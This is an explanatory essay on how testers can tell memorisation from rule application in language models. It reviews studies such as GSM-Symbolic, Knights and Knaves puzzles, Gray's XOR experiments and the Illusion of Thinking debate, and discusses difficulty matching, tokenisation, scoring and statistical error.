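Testers can detect memorised patterns with pairs of questions that look alike but require different answers. In *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024) did this with Knights and Knaves puzzles, in which everyone is either a knight, who always tells the truth, or a knave, who always lies. Suppose Ann says "Ben is a knave" and Ben says "We are both knights". Then Ann must be a knight and Ben a knave. If Ben instead says "At least one of us is a knave", Ann must be a knave and Ben a knight. A model that has memorised the first puzzle may give the same answer to the second.

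The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o-mini on up to 1,000 puzzles of each size, then changed the puzzles slightly. Their memorisation score is:

accuracy × (1 − share of solved puzzles that the model still solves after the change)

If a model solves 90 of 100 puzzles and still solves 60 of those 90 after the change, its score is 0.9 × (1 − 60/90) = 0.3. An unreliable model can get a positive score without having memorised anything. If it has a 60% chance of solving each puzzle, changed or not, its score will be about 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. This kind of unreliability can't raise the score above 0.25, which corresponds to 50% accuracy.

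On training puzzles with eight people, scores reached about 0.5, so the models had probably memorised many of them. Scores were generally higher on training puzzles than on test puzzles, and were also higher when the researchers changed a statement than when they changed only names or the order of statements. When a puzzle said that knights lie and knaves tell the truth, the models got almost nothing right. This may have little to do with remembered puzzles, because the models would also fail if they habitually used the words' normal meanings.

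Memorisation did not stop the models from learning how to solve the puzzles. As they memorised more training puzzles, they also solved more new ones, and training on puzzles of one size usually helped with other sizes. Llama 3 8B also became more consistent on the training puzzles it could solve. A model with a high memorisation score may therefore still have learned something general.

Knights and Knaves puzzles were hard for most 2024 models without fine-tuning. OpenAI's o1 solved 86% of those with eight people, while the next best model solved 11%. Since then, the puzzles have become training material. *Sharpness-Guided Group Relative Policy Optimization via Probability Shaping* (2025), for example, describes reinforcement learning on puzzles with three to seven people. Solving them is therefore now only weak evidence that a model can handle an unfamiliar kind of problem.

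Fascendini and colleagues applied the same idea to much newer models by altering riddles. The models did far worse on the altered riddles than on the originals. In one original, there are 10 peaches, someone takes 7 away, and you now have 7 because you are the one who took them. In the altered version, you start with 10 peaches, someone takes 3 away, and you have 7 left by ordinary subtraction.

People found the altered riddles easier than the originals, so the alterations had not made the questions harder in general. This helps to explain the models' drop in accuracy, as do the types of error. Of the models' wrong answers to altered riddles, 90.8% were based on a trick that was no longer there, while 57.6% of people's wrong answers to the originals came from taking the question literally.

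The comparison between humans and models is less fair on the original riddles, because the researchers left out eight human answers from people who already knew the riddle but did not remove riddles that a model had memorised. The human score on the originals also depends heavily on the marking. It fell from 50.5% to 36.7% when the researchers accepted only the standard answer instead of any logically valid one, while the human score on the altered riddles changed by only about 3 points.

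### Keeping the rule and changing the wording

One way to test for memorised patterns is to compare a model's answers to questions that look different but require the same method. Mirzadeh and colleagues built a well-known test of this kind, GSM-Symbolic, in 2024. They turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates and produced 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. Most of the 25 models they tested scored lower on the new versions, which they took as a sign that language models do not reason logically.

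Later models have also tended to score lower on GSM-Symbolic, but not by much. Singh and colleagues tested 14 models and settings, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5. Scores fell by an average of 2.4 points, with falls ranging from 0.5 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 5.2 for GPT-5.1 at its medium reasoning setting.

They also made larger changes by having language models write a new story around the same calculation, so that a spreading disease might become a spreading rumour. People checked the rewritten questions. Average accuracy fell 4.0 points from GSM8K, compared with 1.2 for ordinary paraphrases. When they rewrote GSM-Symbolic questions in this way, accuracy fell 8.3 points. Models were less likely to solve rewritten questions that differed more from the originals.

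A tester can replace the symbols in tasks with exact rules. Ma, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Abstract and Reasoning Abilities Through A Theoretical Perspective*, gave models tasks such as binary arithmetic, then replaced 0 and 1 with other symbols, such as A and B. Their memory dependence score is accuracy with the original symbols minus accuracy with the new ones. Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.11 when only the operators changed and 0.42 when the numbers changed.

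The memory dependence score does not measure only reliance on memory. The rules stay in their original symbols, so the model also has to translate between the two sets of symbols. The score also depends on the model's initial accuracy. A model that falls from 90% to 50% scores 0.4, while one that falls from 20% to zero scores only 0.2, even though it no longer gets any answers right. When the researchers prompted QwQ 32B to reason step by step, its average accuracy across the tasks rose from 0.22 to 0.50, and its memory dependence for numbers rose from 0.23 to 0.50. The second increase may only reflect the model's higher initial accuracy.

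Ma and colleagues also tested computer science students, who scored 97% on a task with operations on remapped bits but only 47% on a harder one with remapped strings. A model could do badly on the second task for the same reasons as the students, without relying on memorised patterns.

Fine-tuning produced clearer evidence of memorisation. After fine-tuning on remapped data, Llama 3.1 8B improved from 13% to 60% on the bit task, but it made no similar gain on tasks with a different remapping and did slightly worse on some of them. It seems to have learned particular substitutions rather than how to apply a rule to any symbols.

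### Why a lower score is not proof of memorisation

Changing a question can affect more than how familiar it is. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the GSM-Symbolic test with 20 of the original models, all open and with fewer than 30 billion weights. Only eight showed a statistically significant change. At the usual threshold of 5%, about one of the 20 would show one by chance.

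The original study had only 100 base questions, so its scores were imprecise. A score of 80 out of 100 has a margin of error of about plus or minus 8 points. The 50 versions of each question add less information than 50 independent questions would, because they share a structure and tend to be easy or hard together. Długosz and colleagues allowed for this by treating each template, with all its versions, as a single unit in their analysis.

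The new versions also contained larger numbers than the originals. After controlling for this, the change was no longer significant for four of the eight models. These models may have known how to solve the problems but made more arithmetic mistakes.

The researchers then reworded the worked examples in the prompt, and the models responded in different ways:

- Phi-2 still did worse on the new versions when it wrote its answers in words, but not when it wrote a program that did the arithmetic. Its difficulty was probably with calculation.
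- Gemma 2B no longer did significantly worse when the examples first listed the known quantities. It may have been losing track of which number belonged to what.
- Llama 3 8B often gave no answer at all with the reworded examples, so the format itself seems to have caused trouble.
- For Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral 7B, the researchers found no better explanation than learned patterns.

Rewriting a question can also change its meaning. In one question from Singh and colleagues, a shopper with $1,100 spends all but $11, and the answer is 1,088 packets of pretzels. In a variant that they describe as often harder, she "spent $1100" and gets 1% of her money back as change. The intended answer is still 1,088, but a model that reads the question carefully could answer 1,099, which is correct if she spent the full $1,100.

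How they chose their rewritten questions probably also enlarged the fall. They gave each one to three other models. They treated a question as probably easy if all three models agreed, and kept it only if its similarity to the original fell within a certain range. The originals did not go through this filter. With the filter at its strictest setting, which removed every question on which the three models agreed, the relative fall reached about 28% for questions that combined several kinds of change.

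Shelat and colleagues asked three models to design finite automata, simple machines that read a string one symbol at a time and then accept or reject it. All three had answered every factual question about automata correctly. The 90 seen problems came from public course material. The researchers wrote 60 of the 180 unseen problems by hand and generated the rest from random automata. The unseen problems differed from the seen ones in difficulty as well as familiarity.

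| Model | Seen problems | Unseen problems | Unseen, choosing among four methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 84.2% | 20.7% | 24.1% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 89.5% | 59.1% | Often timed out |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85.0% | 29.3% | 54.0% |

Shelat and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to memorisation, but the unseen problems may also have been harder. In their example, all three models could build a machine that accepts strings of a's and b's whose third-last letter is "a", but none could build one that requires the fourth-last letter to be "a" and also forbids "bb" before any "a". The second problem is less familiar, but it also has an extra condition and more to keep track of. The researchers classed 74 of the 180 unseen problems as hard. Without seen problems of matching difficulty, nobody can tell how much of the fall is due to novelty.

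The last column of the table is also evidence against a simple explanation based on memorisation. Prompting models to explore four standard ways of building an automaton raised Gemini's score by almost 25 points. The problems were just as new as before, so much of the original failure must have come from how the model approached them.

A model's wrong answers can be better evidence of memorisation than how far its score falls. If a model still gives the original answer after the numbers in a question have changed, an arithmetic mistake is an unlikely explanation. Singh and colleagues found some cases like this while checking their questions. The riddle study is also persuasive because most of the models' errors were the kind expected from memorisation, and models did worse on the altered version of a riddle if they had memorised the original.

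### Running a similarity baseline

A model that has never seen a question, or a template for it, may still predict the answer from similar examples. For instance, changing one letter of a string rarely changes whether it contains more than five vowels, so a program that copies the answer of the most similar training string will often be right. Copying is less reliable when the task is to say whether the number of vowels is even, because replacing any vowel with a consonant changes the answer.

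To test whether memorised patterns could explain a model's answers, the tester can run simple similarity methods on the same training and test data. A nearest-neighbour method finds the most similar training examples and picks the most common answer among them. A kernel method uses all the examples but gives more weight to similar ones. If these methods do as well as the model, the test can't show that the model applied a rule. If they fail and the model succeeds, similarity is a less likely explanation. The model may still use a different measure of similarity, so the tester should try several.

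### A rule with one missing entry

Gray (2026), in *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, designed a task on which the usual similarity methods are certain to fail. The task uses a row of 101 cells, each containing 0 or 1. At every step, each cell's new value is the XOR of its own value and those of its two neighbours, which is 1 if an odd number of the three values are 1, and 0 otherwise.

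Three cells have eight possible patterns, so the whole rule is a table with eight entries. Gray trained small transformers to predict how the row would change, but gave them no direct feedback on one entry. If the missing entry is 111, whose correct output is 1, the other seven are:

| Cells that differ from 111 | Patterns | Output |
|---|---|---|
| One | 110, 101, 011 | 0 |
| Two | 100, 010, 001 | 1 |
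| Three | 000 | 0 |

The three nearest patterns all vote for 0, which is the wrong answer. The nearest five give at least three votes for 0 and at most two for 1, and all seven give four for 0 and three for 1.

Weighting the votes doesn't help. If patterns that differ in one, two and three cells have weights w₁, w₂ and w₃, the total for the correct answer minus the total for the wrong one is:

3w₂ − 3w₁ − w₃

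A similarity method gives nearer patterns at least as much weight as distant ones, so w₁ is at least as large as w₂, and the result can't be positive. The same holds for the other seven entries, because changing any one cell reverses XOR's output.

Gray also proves this for longer patterns and common kernel methods. Suppose each pattern has n cells, and its weight is multiplied by r, a number between 0 and 1, for each cell that differs from the missing pattern. The difference between the votes is (1 − r)ⁿ − 1, which is always negative. Decision trees, which sort examples by checking one cell at a time, also fail.

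The transformers had another source of information because they had to predict four steps in a row, using their predictions for one step as the input for the next. If a model wrongly predicts 0 after 111, that error makes the cell and both its neighbours wrong at the following step. The model gets feedback on many of those later values, so training can reduce the errors by correcting the missing entry. Gray used an equation solver to confirm that two steps contain enough information to work out the missing outputs, but one step does not.

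Gray counted a run as successful if the model got the missing entry right at least 70% of the time. Gray first did ten runs for each of the eight entries, with 50 passes through the data. Only 8 of these 80 runs succeeded, all for the same two entries. Gray then repeated the runs for the other six entries with 220 passes, and 47 of 60 succeeded. All ten runs succeeded for four of these entries, but only three did for 000 and four for 111. The best models got the missing entry right 100% of the time.

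The models typically got the missing entry wrong almost every time until their accuracy on the other entries passed about 85%, and then they improved quickly on it. Before that point, they were probably making too many other mistakes for the effect of the missing entry to stand out.

To test whether predicting several steps was necessary, Gray used a more complex rule that depends on five cells and hid 8 of its 32 entries. The proofs about similarity do not cover this rule. All ten runs succeeded when the model passed its probabilities from one step to the next, but one in ten did when it first rounded them to 0 or 1. None succeeded when it predicted only one step. With rounding, 10 of 60 runs also succeeded on a different three-cell rule, even though the three nearest patterns pointed to the wrong answer.

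### A missing pair of operators

Language models normally learn from the correct preceding text, not from their own predictions, so an early mistake in training doesn't spread in this way. Gray's companion experiment used this method. It has seven operations on whole numbers from 0 to 63, such as XOR and OR on their binary digits. The model receives five numbers, a, b, c, d and u, and has to work out which two operations turn a, b and c into d, then apply the second operation to the new number, u.

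For example, given 13, 10, 18, 23 and 8, the model should find that 13 XOR 10 is 7 and that 7 OR 18 is 23. It should then answer 15, which is 7 OR 8. Seven operations form 49 ordered pairs. Gray trained on 48 pairs and tested on the remaining one, repeating this until each pair had been held out once.

| Method | Average accuracy on the missing pair | Range across the 49 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 41.8% | 9.2% to 73.2% |
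| Kernel method | 4.3% | 0% to 18.2% |
| Nearest neighbours | 0% | 0% |

The transformer beat the similarity methods on every pair it had not practised, but it was far less accurate than on the practised pairs, where it scored 88% to 94%. Replacing the names of the operations with arbitrary letters made little difference overall. On the four pairs that Gray examined closely, accuracy fell by roughly 40% to 80% when the model named the operations but skipped the calculations.

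This experiment tests composition more than the learning of a new rule, because the model has practised both operations in other pairs. A program that learned a table for each operation from the training data and then tried every pair scored more than 99% on the pairs for which Gray reports its results. The XOR task goes further, but there too the training data determine the missing entry through its effects on later steps, so the model had to find the rule from indirect evidence alone.

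Gray's results refute the claim that transformers can only predict from similar examples. They do not show that any large language model goes beyond this in practice, as Gray says explicitly. The tasks were small and free of noise, and in the XOR task the training was designed so that a single wrong entry would cause many visible errors. Ordinary text contains far more indirect evidence about rules, but that evidence is less consistent, and nobody knows how often training on ordinary text has the same effect. To check whether a large model is relying on similarity, a tester would have to run the baselines on that model's training data, which is secret for most frontier models.

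## Separating novelty from difficulty, format and chance

A model may do worse on new rules because the questions are harder, because it has trouble with the format, or by chance. Difficulty is easy to overlook. If a model gets each step of a task right 98% of the time and its errors are independent, it will finish a 20-step task without a mistake 67% of the time and a 50-step task 36% of the time. A tester who compared seen rules on 20-step tasks with new rules on 50-step tasks would find accuracy about 30 percentage points lower on the new rules, even if the model applied both equally well.

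### How errors build up over many steps

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, reversed this calculation to find how long a task a model can complete. If a model's accuracy per step is p, its success rate falls to s after about ln(s) ÷ ln(p) steps. For a success rate of 50%, that is 34 steps at 98% accuracy, 69 steps at 99% and 693 steps at 99.9%. Two models with almost equal success rates on short tasks can therefore have very different success rates on long ones.

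The formula assumes that the error rate stays constant and that the model never corrects itself. Sinha and colleagues checked the first assumption with a task that needs no planning. The prompt assigned numbers to a set of five-letter words. At every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, completed 15 turns without error in fewer than half of its runs when it answered without writing out its reasoning.

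Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs went on. To find out why, the researchers edited the record of the model's earlier answers. At turn 100, models did worse than at the start even when the record contained no mistakes, and worse still when it contained many. One error therefore makes the next more likely. Models trained to reason before answering did not have this problem, and they could do far more steps in a single turn. GPT-5 managed more than 2,100 steps, and Claude 4 Sonnet, the next best, managed 432.

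Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, also found that a constant, independent error rate fits real results poorly. They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 on eight repetitive tasks, including reversing a list. In their account, a model pays slightly too much attention to irrelevant tokens. These small inaccuracies add up over a long text and produce a wrong token once they pass a threshold. In a simple case of their formula, the accuracy on a task of length c is:

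accuracy = 1 − e^(−1 ÷ (r × c²))

Here r is a noise rate that depends on the model and the prompt. If a model scores 98% at length 20, this formula predicts 62% at length 40 and 22% at length 80. Constant, independent errors would give 96% and 92%. Accuracy can therefore drop steeply with length even if the model uses the same method throughout.

The full formula fitted most of the results well, but it failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition. It worked when the prompt gave a procedure for adding the digits. Raju and Netrapalli suspect that Gemini had been using different methods for numbers of different lengths.

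### Comparing new and seen rules at equal difficulty

Testers can separate the effects of novelty and difficulty by using both seen and new rules at each of several levels of difficulty. Difficulty includes the number of steps, the length of the string and how much the model has to keep track of. Matching only one of these can leave a large difference in the others. For example, in a string of 20 letters, R moves every letter, whereas X moves only two.

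These features often change together. *COGS* (2020), a test in which models convert English sentences into logical formulas, includes sentences with more layers of nesting than those in training. Such sentences tend to be longer, so poor results on them may come from length as well as unfamiliar structure.

With a small model, the tester doesn't have to judge whether two rules are equally hard. The tester trains one copy of the model on the first rule and tests it on the second, and does the reverse with another copy. Each rule is then new to one copy and familiar to the other, so averaging over the two rules removes the effect of any difference in their difficulty.

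The table shows hypothetical scores for a model on seen and new rules.

| Steps | Seen rules | New rules | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99% | 97% | 2 | 1.1 |
| 20 | 90% | 75% | 15 | 1.1 |
| 50 | 60% | 33% | 27 | 1.1 |

Accuracy was 66 points lower on new rules at 50 steps than on seen rules at 5 steps. But accuracy on the seen rules alone fell by 39 points from 5 to 50 steps, which leaves 27 points attributable to novelty.

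The gap in points grows with length, but it could do so even if novelty mattered equally at every length, because a score of 99% leaves little room for a gap. Log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers, reduce this problem. At 20 steps, the model gets nine answers right for every wrong one on seen rules and three on new rules, so its log-odds are 2.2 and 1.1. The difference is about the same at every length, which means novelty cuts the odds of a correct answer to a third.

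The choice of scale can still affect the conclusion. If the tester converts the same scores into error rates per step, new rules triple the error rate at 5 steps but only about double it at 50. The tester should therefore choose a scale before seeing the results. A score of 100% has infinite log-odds, a problem usually best solved by adding harder questions.

Another way to stop errors from building up is to supply the correct result of every earlier step and score only the next one. Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026), in *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, did this with a hidden formula that models had to uncover term by term. Each prompt contained the earlier terms and new data, and the model could find the next term by removing the earlier terms' effect from the data. The researchers picked every term at random, so the earlier terms gave no clue to the next and the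 chance of guessing it was known. For example, if each term combined three of 12 variables, there would be 220 possible terms and a guess would be right 0.45% of the time.

Without tools, both small and frontier models became much worse at finding the next term as the number of known terms grew. The prompt contained no mistakes, so earlier mistakes can't explain this. Each step was of the same kind but required more calculation. When the models could write and run code, their accuracy did not collapse.

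### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

In June 2025, a paper from Apple started a public argument about what such failures mean. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested reasoning models on four puzzles whose size they could adjust:

- In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.
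- In Checker Jumping, n red and n blue checkers on a line change places by sliding and jumping, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
- In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there.
- In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks.

The models included o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They had 25 attempts at each puzzle size, and Claude and DeepSeek could write up to 64,000 tokens. On every puzzle, accuracy fell to almost zero beyond a certain size. Near that point, the models began to write less reasoning, although they were well below their token limits. Including the solution procedure in the prompt did not help on the Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed problem-solving abilities that generalise.

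Claude almost always solved the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that familiarity may have mattered, because larger River Crossing puzzles may be rare on the web. But the two puzzles also differ in how many moves are possible at each point and in how complicated the constraints are, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of familiarity.

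Critics proposed simpler explanations. The blog post *beware general claims about generalizable reasoning* warned against overlooking mundane causes in favour of the hypothesis being tested. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, pointed out that River Crossing cannot be solved with six or more pairs if the boat holds three people. The original study included these unsolvable puzzles and marked models as failing them.

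Lawsen also argued that the models were hitting limits on the length of their answers. At about 10 tokens per move, the 64,000-token limit allows solutions for 12 or 13 disks. Most models failed before nine disks, so they had not reached that limit. Lawsen attributed this to models cutting long answers short, and he cited an output that broke off "to avoid making this too long". When he asked for a program that would print the solution for 15 disks, several models succeeded with very high accuracy, though he ran only a few trials. This test separates knowing a procedure from carrying it out, but it is weak evidence of generalisation because programs for the Tower of Hanoi are common in textbooks.

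In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues removed the unsolvable puzzles and the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. They also replied that the first wrong move usually comes long before any limit. With eight disks it comes at around move 40 of 255, and with ten disks within the first 100 of 1,023. Many River Crossing failures occurred with only three pairs, where a short solution exists. To check whether random token sampling caused the failures, they made DeepSeek-R1 always choose the most probable token. It then failed at eight disks, but with the usual sampling it solved 18% of those puzzles.

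The early errors are good evidence against the output limit as the main cause. They also suggest the error rate depends on the puzzle's size. A first mistake after about 40 moves corresponds to an error rate of 2.5% per move. At that rate, a model would solve the five-disk puzzle only 46% of the time, but Claude solved it almost every time.

Later experiments changed one part of the set-up at a time. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves per request, each time starting from the position it had reached. It still began to fail at around eight disks, so the length of the answer does not fully explain the failures. On solvable River Crossing puzzles, it succeeded with as many as 100 pairs when the boat held four people, but had most trouble with four and five pairs when the boat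 held three. The number of pairs is therefore a poor measure of the puzzle's difficulty.

Raju and Netrapalli kept the Tower of Hanoi at ten disks and varied only the number of moves they asked for. They numbered the disks in random order so that a memorised solution would not fit, and supplied a procedure that gave the right disk for each move. Accuracy still fell as the number of moves grew, in line with their formula. They take this as evidence that small errors accumulate and reasoning does not collapse. Other mechanisms could produce a similar curve, but their design has the advantage of changing the task's length without changing the puzzle.

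*LEAD* (2026) also gives the model the best strategy, and requires it to write both its move and the resulting position. A tester can then see whether the model chose the wrong move, or chose the right one but recorded the new position incorrectly. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), a system solved the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes over a million moves. It assigned each move to a separate model call, chose between answers by voting, and discarded answers that showed signs of being unreliable. The models could evidently do the individual steps, and the surrounding system made them reliable enough to solve the whole puzzle.

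*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) also found the collapse in newer models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. On its nine puzzles, accuracy often dropped by more than 50% beyond a certain difficulty. Utsho and colleagues argue that a model following a real procedure should get worse gradually, while one relying on patterns should fail abruptly.

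That argument doesn't work for the Tower of Hanoi, where each extra disk doubles the number of moves. A model that gets 99% of moves right, with independent errors, would solve 73% of puzzles with five disks, 28% with seven and fewer than 1% with nine. Utsho and colleagues give the formula for this calculation. To find out whether novelty contributes to the collapse, researchers would have to compare familiar and unfamiliar rules on puzzles of equal difficulty, which none of these studies did.

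### Checking that the model can read and answer the question

Format problems can also look like a failure to apply a rule. Before the main test, the tester should check that the model understands the notation, as Thimmaiah and colleagues did with multiple-choice questions. For string rules, the tester can ask the model to copy a string or apply a familiar rule in the same notation. If the model fails, its score on X in that notation is weak evidence of whether it can apply new rules.

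Tokenisation needs a separate check because a model may receive "bcde" as one token or several, and it may not reliably identify the letters in a longer token. Putting spaces between the letters usually gives each its own token. The tester can run the model's tokeniser to confirm this and to check that questions about seen and new rules have similar numbers of tokens.

Changes in notation can greatly affect accuracy. Raju and Netrapalli had Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrite numbers as polynomials before multiplying them, so that each digit had a label showing its place. With these labels, Flash was more accurate than the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro was with an ordinary prompt. If a tester used labels for the seen rules but not for the new ones, the difference in accuracy could easily be mistaken for an effect of novelty.

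The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking* suggests further checks on the questions and the scoring:

- A solver should confirm that every question has an answer.
- The output limit should leave room for the longest correct answer and the reasoning before it. The tester should count answers that hit the limit separately from wrong answers.
- The instructions should match the scoring. Lawsen notes that the Blocks World prompt asked for the fewest possible moves, although the checker accepted any valid solution. A model that followed the prompt would have been attempting a much harder problem.

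The tester should also write several versions of the prompt in advance and use all of them for both seen and new rules. If the model scores lower on new rules under every wording, the wording is unlikely to be the cause. If the gap appears under only one wording, the tester should check that prompt for problems before attributing the gap to the rules.

### Symbols that the model has never been trained on

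A model may be unable to process an invented symbol, although using one seems a good way to stop the model from answering from memory. In *To See the Unseen*, Lazić, Fowl and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on logic problems of the form "If A then B. A is true. Is B true?" The models learned to write out each step before answering. Each symbol was a single token, and the researchers kept 100 of these tokens out of training for the test.

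The standard transformers did well with familiar symbols but failed when even one symbol was new. They had learned never to write tokens that were unused in training. In their reasoning, they left out the new symbol or replaced it with a familiar one. The researchers then added a mechanism that copies tokens directly from the problem and trained on a wider variety of symbols. This fixed the failure when only the symbol in the question was new, but not when all the symbols were new.

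Part of the remaining problem lay in the tokens' embeddings, the numbers that represent them inside the model. During training, the embeddings of the unused tokens became almost identical, so the model could hardly tell one new symbol from another. Lazić and colleagues prove that this happens under a standard training method. Each update multiplies the distance between the embeddings of two unused tokens by at most:

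1 − ηλ + ηr²p

Here η is the learning rate, which controls the size of the update, and λ is the strength of weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero. The size of the signal that reaches the model's last layer is at most r, and p is the highest probability the model gives to either token. As the model learns that these tokens never appear, p approaches zero. Once r²p is smaller than λ, the whole expression is below 1 and the embeddings move closer together.

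When the researchers froze the embeddings at their random starting values, the models could solve problems made up entirely of new symbols. Resetting the embeddings every 100 steps also worked if the model had the copying mechanism or enough variety in its training. The models could therefore learn the logic in a way that transferred to new symbols, and their earlier failures came from how they represented and produced those symbols.

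Lazić and colleagues found a milder form of the same problem in Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google with 99 tokens reserved for later use. They measured how closely the tokens' embeddings align, on a scale where 1 means they point in exactly the same direction. In the smallest model, the average was 0.78 for reserved tokens and 0.09 for ordinary ones. In the largest, the averages were 0.24 and 0.01. The smallest model needed about 5,000 fine-tuning steps to reach 90% accuracy on logic problems written with reserved tokens, but fewer than 500 when the problems used letters or English adjectives.

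Testers can also make the opposite mistake and treat a word as new when it appeared in the model's pre-training data. Kim, Linzen and Smolensky warned of this in 2022, and *The Validity of Evaluation Results* confirmed their finding. Scores fell when the words were truly new, which may be partly because the embeddings for those words were poorly trained.

A made-up word such as "florp" avoids the worst of both problems, since most models will split it into a few familiar pieces. The tester can check the word by defining it as R in some prompts and as X in others. If the model fails in both cases, it probably has trouble with the word or the definition. If it fails only with X, the tester can look more closely at rule X.

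### Scoring answers and sorting errors

For symbolic rules, the main score should normally be exact match, which counts an answer as correct only if every symbol is right. Partial credit can reward a model for ignoring the rule. Since X changes only two letters, a model that copies a 20-letter string unchanged will usually get 90% of the letters right. The tester should decide in advance which differences to overlook, such as quotation marks or extra spaces. Exact match also makes accuracy fall faster on long answers, so accuracy per step is a useful second score.

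The tester needs to know what score a model could get without using the rule. Random guessing almost never gets a long string right, but it gets half of yes-or-no questions right on average. On 50 such questions, it scores 60% or more about one time in ten. A fixed habit can do better than guessing, as with the drawn matches in the football test, so the tester should also run a program that always gives the habitual answer.

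Wrong answers are more informative if the tester lists the likely ones before the test. Suppose the prompt defines "reverse" as X and asks the model to reverse "bcde" and then double the last letter.

| Answer | What the model probably did |
|---|---|
| "ecdbb" | Applied both rules correctly |
| "edcbb" | Used the usual meaning of "reverse" |
| "ecdb" | Applied X and left out the doubling |
| "bcdee" | Doubled the last letter and left out X |
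| "ecdeb" | Applied the rules in the wrong order |
| "edcb" | Used the usual meaning and left out the doubling |
| Anything else | Made a slip, or did something the tester did not foresee |

A model that gives many answers of the second kind is relying on habit. Omitting rules or applying them in the wrong order suggests that the model has trouble combining them. If most errors fall in the last row and become more common on longer strings, the model probably has the right procedure but executes it unreliably. The tester should discard strings for which two rows give the same result. On longer tasks, the tester should classify only the first wrong step, because it may have caused the later errors.

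Models can make different kinds of errors as questions get harder. In RELIC, a test from New York University, models receive the rules of an artificial language and must decide whether a string belongs to it. According to the news site The Decoder, models usually worked through the rules on short strings. On harder questions, they sometimes guessed that a string was valid because it was long, or only checked whether its symbols appeared somewhere in the rules. The researchers used another model, o4-mini, to identify these strategies, and people who reviewed a sample agreed with it about 70% of the time. Despite that uncertainty, the result is a reason to sort errors separately at each level of difficulty, since a model may apply a rule to short strings and fall back on a surface pattern for long ones.

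### Counting rules instead of answers

A large number of answers can make a score look more precise than it is. Suppose a tester writes 20 new rules with 50 questions each, and a model gets 60% of the 1,000 answers right. If the answers were independent, the standard error would be 1.5 percentage points. But answers to questions about the same rule tend to be right or wrong together, as do answers to versions of the same GSM-Symbolic template, so the true standard error is probably larger.

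A within-rule correlation measures this tendency. It is 0 if answers about the same rule are no more alike than answers about different rules, and 1 if the model gets each rule either entirely right or entirely wrong. With m questions per rule and a correlation of ρ, the number of independent answers that would carry the same information is:

total answers ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

If ρ is 0.3, the 1,000 answers are equivalent to about 64 independent answers (1,000 ÷ 15.7). The standard error rises to 6.1 points, and the 95% margin of error grows from about ±3 points to about ±12. A difference of 8 points between this model and another could then easily be due to the choice of rules.

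Adding questions about the same rules hardly helps. With 200 questions per rule, the 4,000 answers would be worth only about 66 independent ones. Writing more rules works much better. With 100 rules and 10 questions each, the tester still collects 1,000 answers, but they are worth about 270 independent answers and the standard error falls to 3 points.

The correlation is rarely known beforehand, but the tester can avoid estimating it. If every rule has the same number of questions, the tester can calculate one score per rule and base the margin of error on how much those scores vary. To compare two models on the same rules, the tester takes the difference between their scores on each rule, which removes much of the variation caused by some rules being harder than others. A test with a single new rule, such as X, can give a precise score for that rule but does not measure how much the result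 would change with a different one.

### Asking the same question more than once

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so one attempt may not be typical. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how often leading models succeed consistently on questions that people find easy. The test has 544 prompts in families of four closely related variants. Eight families ask models to manipulate symbols by a rule while ignoring what the symbols mean.

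The five best of the 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try. They averaged 85.8% when they had to answer all four variants in a family correctly and consistently across repeated attempts. The gap was far larger for weaker models. One scored only 18.6% for consistency, although models in the same comparison almost always got at least one of several attempts right.

Some of this drop is unavoidable. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get four answers in a row right only 89% of the time. Kelly and colleagues also built each family of questions from a prompt that at least one of five models had got wrong at least once in four attempts, so the scores don't represent easy questions in general. They also don't apply equally to every kind of task, since 73% of the wrong answers came from visual perception.

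Repeating a prompt helps separate a stable mistake from a random one. A prompt might redefine "reverse" so that "bcde" becomes "ecdb". If the model answers "edcb" on every attempt, it is probably following the word's usual meaning. If it answers "ecdb" on most attempts and makes a different mistake each time it fails, it can apply the new definition but does so unreliably.

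## Comparing fine-tuned small models with frontier models

Researchers commonly compare a small model trained on a task with a frontier model that they only prompt. The small model often wins easily. But the two differ in much more than their ability to combine rules, so the margin alone doesn't show which is better at combining them. Some of the most striking wins come from a training method that forces a small model to use the examples it is given.

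### Training on rules that keep changing

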